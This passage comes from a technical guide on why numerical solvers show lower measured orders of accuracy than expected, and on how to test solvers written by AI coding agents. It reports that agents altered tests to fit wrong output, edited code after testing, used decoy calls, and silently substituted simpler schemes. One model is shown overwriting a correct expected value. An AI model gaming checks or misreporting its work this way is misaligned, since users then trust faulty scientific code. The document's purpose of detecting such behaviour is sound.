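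Shocks are the best-known case. Suppose a computed front, with u = 1 on one side and 0 on the other, is one cell out of place on a grid of N cells. One value is then wrong by 1 and the rest are right. The mean error is 1/N, the root-mean-square error is 1/√N, and the largest error is 1 on every grid. The measured order of the same program is therefore 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on which of these errors the user computes. Shock-handling code can reduce the order further. Bishnu and colleagues give two examples that are common in finite-volume solvers, limiters that suppress overshoots and dissipative formulas for the flow between cells.

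Rough starting data have a similar effect, especially with Crank–Nicolson, which hardly damps the very short waves in a kink or a jump. In *Crank-Nicolson time-marching*, Giles computes the price of a stock option, whose payoff has a kink. With the time step h in a fixed ratio to the grid spacing, the price converged at first order, its first derivative didn't converge, and the error in its second derivative grew as the grid was refined. A smaller ratio seemed to help, but the same behaviour returned on much finer grids.

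The standard way to remove the short waves is to replace the first Crank–Nicolson step with two half-steps of backward Euler. Giles reports that option pricing needs four half-steps in place of the first two steps to get second-order accuracy everywhere, a result from Giles and Carter's *Convergence analysis of Crank–Nicolson and Rannacher time-marching*. A few backward Euler steps at the start of a Crank–Nicolson program can therefore look like a substitution but may be the work of an expert.

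Wulff and Evans (2015), in *Runge-Kutta Time Semidiscretizations of Semilinear PDEs with Non-Smooth Data*, find that an implicit Runge–Kutta scheme of order p converges at order pℓ/(p + 1), where ℓ measures the smoothness of the starting data. Full order requires ℓ = p + 1. With ℓ = 2.5, a genuine fourth-order scheme has a measured order of two.

Smooth problems can also cause trouble if they are stiff. In *Spatial Manifestations of Order Reduction in Runge-Kutta Methods*, Rosales, Seibold and colleagues (2017) used four implicit Runge–Kutta schemes that solve for one stage at a time. They applied them to a heat equation whose exact solution is cos t at every point, with 10,000 grid points so that practically all the error came from the time scheme.

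| Formal order | Measured order of u | Measured order of ∂u/∂x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (backward Euler) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

This kind of scheme loses accuracy because the error at the ends of the rod doesn't match the error in the interior. Each stage is a solve much like a backward Euler step, and it produces an error in the interior. The program imposes the exact boundary values at the ends, so the error there is zero. A thin layer forms between the ends and the interior in which the error is proportional to h², and the layers from different stages generally don't cancel.

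This order reduction occurs only when the boundary values or the source change with time. On this problem, it explains why a fourth-order scheme might measure as second-order, but not as first-order. Rosales and colleagues add that multistep schemes such as BDF don't suffer from it, so it can't explain why a BDF2 program measures as first-order. Explicit Runge–Kutta schemes do suffer from it when boundary values vary with time, according to *Explicit Runge–Kutta Methods that Alleviate Order Reduction* (2023).

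The most common innocent cause of a low measured order may be that some other error is larger than the one under test. When Jeong and colleagues kept 100 cells and halved only the time step, the measured order of Crank–Nicolson was 2.06, then −1.20, then −0.19, although the scheme was working correctly. Its time error had at first partly cancelled the spatial error, and once the time error was gone, the spatial error remained. Bishnu and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the results of successive runs on the same grid, which cancels the spatial error because it is nearly the same in each run.

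The dominant error may come from a small part of the domain. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* ran FEniCSx, a widely used finite-element package, on the catheter problem. Quadratic elements on an ordinary mesh gave a measured order of only 1.09, because the electric field changes sharply at the edges of the electrode. Cubic elements on a mesh refined to a nanometre at those edges gave 4.8.

The measured error may also come from the reference data. Fazliani and Udell found that programs using the exact formula for advection kept an error of about 0.001, because the reference data came from a finite-volume code with errors of its own. Against such data, even an exact solver has a measured order of accuracy of zero, since refining the grid does not reduce its error.

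Finally, a scheme can be so accurate that rounding error hides its order. One fifth-order scheme in *Normal Equations and Discrete Energy Structures for High-Order Streamline Diffusion* reached the limit of floating-point arithmetic at the smallest step, and the paper left that rate out of its average. RK4 on y' = −y reaches the limit at a step of about 0.0004. Anyone who compares the errors at h = 0.0002 and h = 0.0001 is measuring rounding error, and may conclude that a correct RK4 program doesn't converge.

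## How to test the delivered solver

A coding agent normally runs some tests before it hands over a solver and reports that they passed, but that report is weaker evidence of a correct solver than it seems. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune gave 15 models 17 finite-element tasks from solid mechanics, ranging from stress updates in metals to vibrating structures. Each task specified the formulation in detail, including the element type and any time-integration formula. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote correct code in 87.1% of attempts without running any code.

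The researchers then let six of the models run and revise their code inside two agent programs. The agents finished and submitted 249 programs that were wrong, and they had run checks of their own on every one of them. These are the weaknesses Hamdi and colleagues found in those checks (a submission can have several):

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
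| Relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix | 70.3% |
| Shared an error or an untested assumption with the code | 28.5% |
| Altered the test, or the reading of it, to fit the output | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% |
| Tolerated errors too large to detect anything | 4.4% |

In one case from the last row, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking, so a structure that didn't move would have passed. In another case, Kimi K3 had written the correct stress as the expected value. When its program gave a different result, Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program.

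Three language models sorted the 249 cases and agreed completely on only 104, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also describe wrong implementations, not substitutions. The benchmark compared outputs with a reference, so it counted a sign error as a failure but would have counted a different scheme with matching output as a success. The weaknesses matter here because a substituted solver would pass the same checks.

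### What a separate tester adds

A model that writes good solvers does not necessarily write good tests. In a separate part of the study, a test counted only if it accepted the correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1, the best coder, met this standard with 49.9% of its tests, and GPT-6 Astra with 82.6%.

Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried splitting the work between two agents. One wrote the code, and the other received the task description and a compiled copy of the program, without the source, and decided when to submit. With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts in a row would all be correct was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable in a single pass. Some of the gain may come from being able to run code rather than from having a separate tester, because the single-pass models couldn't run code and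 the researchers never ran either model alone in the agent program.

In one recorded run with the roles reversed, Fable's first program for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about 10⁻¹¹. Most people would take that as proof that the program was correct, but Astra found failures when it tried other loads and meshes. It later moved every boundary point by the same amount, which should have moved the interior by that amount too, but didn't. The cause was a wrong derivative in the element formulas.

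Keeping the source away from the tester can help because a faulty implementation can distort the tests. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents write checks for general software from a written requirement and an existing implementation. When the implementation violated the requirement, the share of tasks with faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though the agents had instructions to follow the requirement. An agent that has just read a function called `backward_euler_step` may well test for the function's existing behavior instead of checking that it implements backward Euler.

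Good reference data don't guarantee good test coverage either. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a solver for the equations that govern light and matter in the early universe. The agent could compare its results with those of CLASS, an established program, and its target was 0.1% agreement. For a while it tested at only one set of cosmological parameters. The finished solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its main outputs, but its accuracy wasn't acceptable in every regime, and Anthropic's account says it isn't ready for production use.

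*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. Yang added an agent that checks units, well-posedness, stability and convergence before the code runs, and conservation laws and physical bounds afterwards. Wrong answers delivered without a warning fell from 42% to 1.5% of 134 test cases. In a combustion problem, the agent rejected explicit RK4 because the equations were too stiff.

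Yang works for the company that develops the system and declares this as a significant conflict of interest. Twelve of the 134 cases were also used to design the judge, and 50 were inputs chosen to be difficult. The remaining 72 came from 12 outside scientists through an independent coordinator, and the success rate on these rose from 53% to 89%, which is still a large effect. The checks are textbook material, and most can be run without an agent.

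The six tests below are ordered from quickest to slowest. Their expected results come from formulas worked out on paper, so those results can't share an error with the program. The tests should import the delivered file rather than a pasted copy, since agents sometimes change code after testing it.

### One step at z = −10

The cheapest test takes a single step of y' = λy from y = 1, with λ and h chosen so that z = hλ = −10:

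```
from solver import step            # the delivered file
lam, h = -100.0, 0.1
f = lambda t, y: lam * y
print(step(f, 0.0, np.array([1.0]), h))
```

An implicit step function may also want the derivative, which is just λ. The result is the growth factor R(−10), and the growth factors derived earlier give a different number for each scheme:

| Result | Scheme |
|---|---|
| −9 | explicit Euler |
| 91 | backward Euler's formula with an explicit guess in place of the solve |
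| 41 | Heun's method, whatever its label |
| 291 | RK4 |
| 0.091 | backward Euler |
| −0.667 | Crank–Nicolson |
| 0.000045 | e⁻¹⁰, the exact answer |

None of the first six is close to the exact answer, because the step is deliberately very long to make the schemes disagree. At z = −0.1, Heun's method gives 0.9050 and Crank–Nicolson gives 0.9048, a difference that is easy to miss.

A program that returns the exact answer uses an exponential formula, takes many small steps internally, or contains the known solution. A result of exactly 0 or 1 suggests that the program clips its values.

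Looking for the step size at which the program blows up is a weaker version of this test, because different methods can have the same limit. NTNU's *Numerical stability in ODEs* works out the limits for y' = −4y, and explicit Euler and Heun's method both become unstable at h = 1/2. One step at z = −10 distinguishes them. For explicit schemes, passing symbols instead of numbers to the step function is even more informative, because it returns the whole polynomial, which is 1 + z + z²/2 for Heun's method. University of Illinois' *Stability and Stability Functions* uses this version as a class exercise.

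Many delivered programs have no general step function, only a loop written for one equation. The test can still be run on the cooling rod, with the radiation switched off, both ends held at 0, 10 cells and a starting temperature of sin(πx). Central differences multiply that shape by λ = −9.789, so one step of length 1.0216 gives z = −10, and the temperature in the middle of the rod after that step can be compared with the table. Finite elements or a spectral method change λ by a couple of per cent, which is too little to make one scheme look like another. If the program computes its own step from a stability formula, the tester has to override that line.

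A program that splits its equation into terms and solves them separately needs a test for each term. In GPT-4o's reaction–diffusion program, a test of diffusion alone would give a per-step factor of −0.667, as Crank–Nicolson should. The reaction term, ρu(1 − u), can be tested by switching off the diffusion, starting at u = 1.001 and setting ρh = 10, where h is the time step. One step then multiplies u − 1 by about −9, which shows that the program uses explicit Euler for the reaction.

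#### A nonlinear step, and a step that must fail

The linear test can't show whether Newton's method converges, because on a linear equation one iteration gives the exact solution. It also can't separate Crank–Nicolson from the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates f at the average of the old and new states. Donev (2019) notes in lecture slides that the two are identical on linear problems. A step of length 1 on y' = −y² from y = 1 helps with both questions:

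| Scheme | Equation solved | One Newton iteration only |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Euler | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.464 | 0.500 |

Crank–Nicolson and the implicit midpoint rule give the same value after one iteration, so you can tell them apart only by their converged results. Stopping after one iteration is a fault if the request specified a residual, but not necessarily otherwise.

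Neither test reveals a fallback that runs only when the Newton iteration fails, because the iteration doesn't fail in either one. Giving the solver a derivative with the wrong sign on the linear problem, +100 instead of −100, prevents convergence because each Newton iteration then multiplies the error by 20/9. A sound program stops with an error message, possibly after halving the time step a few times. A program with an explicit Euler fallback prints −9, and one that runs ten iterations without checking the result prints about 2,670. This test doesn't work if the program estimates its own derivatives.

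#### Multistep and adaptive solvers

A test of a multistep scheme should run for two steps, because a single step shows little about it. *Stability of integration schemes*, a set of course notes, points out that BDF2 has to be treated as a two-dimensional system because each new value depends on two old ones. A BDF2 program that starts with a backward Euler step gives 0.091 and then −0.028. If the second value is 0.0083, the program is still using backward Euler.

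An adaptive solver will refuse a step this bad, so the tolerance has to be loosened until it doesn't:

```
solve_ivp(f, (0, 0.1), [1.0], method="RK45",
          first_step=0.1, rtol=1e9, atol=1e9)
```

The last value in `sol.y` is about 1,124 for `RK45`, whose formula has more terms than RK4's, and about 0.052 for the implicit `Radau`. SciPy's `BDF` gives about −0.059. It starts at first order, but SciPy's documentation says the standard formula is modified to improve accuracy, and this changes the first step. For library solvers, it's usually easier to read the method name and then check the counters.

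The one-step test takes less than a second and detects nearly every substitution of one time scheme for another, including disguised ones. It does not detect other faults, so a first-order boundary formula, a finite difference in a "spectral" solver and a loop that keeps steps it should reject would all pass.

### Work counters

If `nlu`, the number of LU decompositions, is zero after a call to SciPy's `solve_ivp`, no implicit method from that library ran. A zero in `njev`, the number of Jacobian evaluations, is less reliable evidence because that count also stays at zero if the user passes a constant Jacobian matrix.

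SciPy doesn't report rejected steps, but for `RK45` they can be calculated from `nfev` and the length of `sol.t`. The solver evaluates f twice at startup and six times per attempted step. If `nfev` is 62 and `sol.t` holds nine times, including the start time, the solver attempted ten steps and accepted eight, so it rejected two. This only works without `t_eval`, which fills `sol.t` with the user's output times instead of the solver's steps.

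According to SUNDIALS's *Using CVODE for IVP Solution*, CVODE, a widely used solver for stiff equations, counts steps, failed error tests, linear-solver setups, nonlinear iterations and convergence failures, and reports the order of the last step. The documentation gives a typical range of 1.1 to 1.8 nonlinear iterations per step. Hand-written Newton loops often need more because they start from the previous step's value instead of a prediction. An iteration count that never changes is a warning sign. Exactly one at every step means that the program never repeats the iteration, and exactly ten, where ten is the maximum, probably means that it never converges. Iterations without any linear-solver setups point to repeated substitution, which is useless on a stiff problem.

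For a program without counters, the user can wrap the right-hand side:

```
calls = 0
def counted(t, y):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return f(t, y)
```

Explicit Euler calls the right-hand-side function once per step, Heun's method twice and RK4 four times. Backward Euler also calls it twice if the code uses a guess instead of solving the implicit equation, so the call count alone doesn't identify the scheme.

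A correct adaptive solver also sometimes rejects no steps on a smooth problem. It's better to force a rejection by solving y' = −100y with a first step of 0.1 and the real tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A proper adaptive solver stores a value between 0 and 1, whereas the loop that never rejects a step stored −126.

Counters detect a forgotten `method` argument, an explicit loop labeled as implicit, missing step rejection and, if the program records them, fallbacks. They don't show which implicit formula ran, because backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson do almost the same work. A decoy call can also make the counts look right, as in the program that called a linear solver on a single equation and then returned values from a known formula.

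### A tolerance a thousand times tighter

If a solver really controls its error, asking for more accuracy has to cost something. The step-size formula from the first section makes h proportional to tol^(1/(p+1)), where p is the order of the error estimate. Tightening the tolerance a thousandfold should therefore multiply the number of steps by about

1000^(1/(p+1))

which is 32 for p = 1, 10 for p = 2 and 4 for `RK45`, where p is 4. A variable-order solver such as BDF can respond by raising its order, so its step count may grow less. These are estimates for a smooth problem in which accuracy determines the step, and a factor of 7 where the formula gives 10 is no cause for alarm.

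For the full rod request, which uses Crank–Nicolson with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the thousandfold change lowers the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and requires about ten times as many steps. The residual threshold for stopping Newton's method also has to drop, from 10⁻⁹ to perhaps 10⁻¹². Otherwise the remaining Newton error is as large as the step error being measured, and the program may reject steps unnecessarily.

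If changing the tolerance doesn't change the step count at all, the most obvious explanation is that the program takes fixed steps and ignores its tolerance argument. A cap on the step size could also be the cause.

A third explanation is that the solver is explicit and adaptive and the problem is stiff. Stability then limits the step size, so the solver does nearly the same work at both tolerances. `RK45` is stable down to about z = −3.3, so on the rod with 100 cells it needs roughly 12,000 steps to reach t = 1, whether the user asks for three digits or six. If the user asked for an implicit solver, unchanged work together with an `nlu` of zero is good evidence that they didn't get one.

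The loop that never rejects a step passes this test because it still shortens its later steps when the tolerance is tighter, which is why the forced rejection comes first. This test also doesn't distinguish an explicit solver from an implicit one when the problem isn't stiff.

### Refinement that separates the candidates

The user has probably identified the time scheme by now. A convergence study checks whether the whole solver, including its boundary conditions and spatial discretization, has the requested order of accuracy. The study needs a smooth problem with a known solution and constant boundary values. It also needs at least four resolutions, because the measured order can change over the first few refinements before it settles.

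The usual mistake, described in the last section, is to refine along a path on which the candidates behave alike. So the path has to be chosen with a particular stand-in in mind:

| Requested | Possible stand-in | What to halve | Requested scheme's error | Stand-in's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK4 for an ODE | explicit Euler | h | divided by 16 | divided by 2 |
| Backward Euler, heat equation | explicit Euler | h and Δx together | divided by 2 | blows up |
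| Crank–Nicolson, heat equation | backward Euler | h and Δx together | divided by 4 | divided by 2 |
| Crank–Nicolson, heat equation | Heun's method | h and Δx together | divided by 4 | blows up |
| Second-order insulated end | first-order end | h and Δx together, with Crank–Nicolson | divided by 4 | divided by 2 |
| Crank–Nicolson with Newton | conductivity taken from the old temperature | h and Δx together, conductivity varying with u | divided by 4 | usually divided by 2 |

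The test in the backward Euler row works only because the explicit scheme goes unstable. Both Euler schemes are first order, so on an easy ODE their errors shrink at the same rate when the user halves h. Heun's method and Crank–Nicolson are just as hard to tell apart this way, since both are second order. The one-step test already distinguishes the schemes in both cases and takes far less time.

When the time error and the space error are hard to separate, the user can keep the grid fixed, change the time step, and subtract the results of successive runs, as Bishnu and colleagues did. With three time steps, the ratio of the two differences gives the order in time.

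A convergence study is the best test for crude code that no label describes, such as first-order upwinding in a transport term. But a convergence study alone doesn't show whether the code solves the requested equations, so it can miss a wrong boundary condition. The user can find that error by comparing the code with a written list of the equation's terms, as MooseBench did automatically. An exact solution worked out for the *requested* equation will also expose it, because the program won't converge to that solution.

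### A distorted mesh and a smooth periodic function

On a uniform grid, finite elements and finite differences can give identical numbers, and refinement won't separate them. Moving the grid points will. The smallest example has three nodes, at 0, 0.3 and 1, with the ends held at temperatures 0 and 1 and no heat source. The true solution is a straight line, so the middle node should be at 0.3. Linear finite elements balance the heat flow through the two pieces,

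u₁/0.3 = (1 − u₁)/0.7

and give exactly that. The difference formula for equal spacing, u₀ − 2u₁ + u₂ = 0, gives 0.5.

The same test in two dimensions, known as a patch test, uses a square mesh whose interior nodes have been moved at random by up to a fifth of a cell. It sets the boundary values to 1 + 2x + 3y, with no source and constant conductivity. Linear elements should return 1 + 2x + 3y at every interior node, up to rounding. A program that cannot represent an irregular mesh cannot run the test, which also counts as a failure.

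In one of the cases Hamdi and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its three-dimensional solver only on a cube of side 1 with its edges along the axes. The solver passed all those tests but failed on a distorted mesh, which should have been tested too. GLM-5.2 did much the same and treated a symmetric matrix and the correct volume of the cube as confirmation. On a cube like that, many of the terms that describe an element's shape are constant or zero, so mistakes in them don't show.

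A finite-volume program, or a finite-difference program written carefully for uneven spacing, can pass the one-dimensional version, so passing rules out the crude stencil but doesn't prove that the code assembles finite elements. It also doesn't establish the order of accuracy, because low-order schemes can reproduce a straight line exactly, and it doesn't test time-stepping.

A spectral solver needs the opposite kind of problem, one that is smooth and periodic but contains more than one wave. The function e^(sin x) on the interval from 0 to 2π is convenient. Its exact derivative is cos x · e^(sin x), and it contains waves of every length, each much weaker than the last. Calling the program's derivative routine on it should produce errors like these (the largest error at any grid point):

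| Points | Fourier derivative | Central difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0043 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.00000018 | 0.094 |
| 32 | rounding error | 0.026 |

With 32 points, the Fourier derivative is correct to about 14 digits, while the central difference is wrong in the second decimal place. The central difference has the same error whether the code computes it directly or through a Fourier transform. A higher-order difference has smaller errors than those in the right-hand column, but they still fall by a fixed factor each time the number of points doubles, while the Fourier error falls much faster.

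The user should then check that the time loop calls the routine that passed. Accurate derivatives don't show that the time scheme is correct, since a Fourier method with explicit Euler would have nearly exact derivatives but a first-order error in time.

### The production run

The last test is to run the actual computation at its full length, with its real grid and parameters. A long run on a coarse grid and a short run on the fine one can both miss an instability. The rod at r = 0.51 would pass both, since it is stable on 10 cells and the damage on 100 cells appears only after hundreds of steps.

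Test parameters need the same care, because explicit Euler can be stable at one damping ratio and unstable at a smaller one. If the program will be used over a range of parameters, the most useful tests are at the ends of that range, where diffusivity is highest, damping is weakest, or the reaction is fastest. Testing at only one point in the middle, where Mishra-Sharma's agent was working, can miss an instability.

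The user should turn off clipping, smoothing and NaN replacement before the run so that they don't hide failures. The program should print the scheme, the step sizes, any fallbacks, the number of accepted and rejected steps, and the minimum and maximum values of the solution. Some substitutions are obvious from this log. For example, if an "implicit" run of the rod on 1,000 cells takes two million steps, the user should investigate, because explicit Euler needs that many.

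A development log is also useful, and Mishra-Sharma recommends that the agent keep one that includes which approaches failed and why. The sample entry records that the agent switched from Tsit5, an explicit solver, to Kvaerno5, an implicit one, because Tsit5 couldn't handle a stiff system. If the agent also logged any switch from an implicit solver to an explicit one, users would learn of a change that these tools often don't disclose.

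The production run reveals slow instability, stiffness that appears late and fallbacks that occur only under load. It doesn't reveal a stable scheme of lower order, because that produces a smooth, believable curve however long the run is. To detect such a scheme, the user has to repeat the run with half the step. Suppose the rod takes 200 fixed steps to t = 1. Doubling the number of steps changes the final temperature by about 0.15% with Crank–Nicolson, but by about 11% with backward Euler in its place.

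If a second run with twice the compute isn't feasible, the comparison also works with the step doubled, which takes half the compute of the original run. Backward Euler's answer then changes even more, by about 25%, while Crank–Nicolson's changes by 0.6%.
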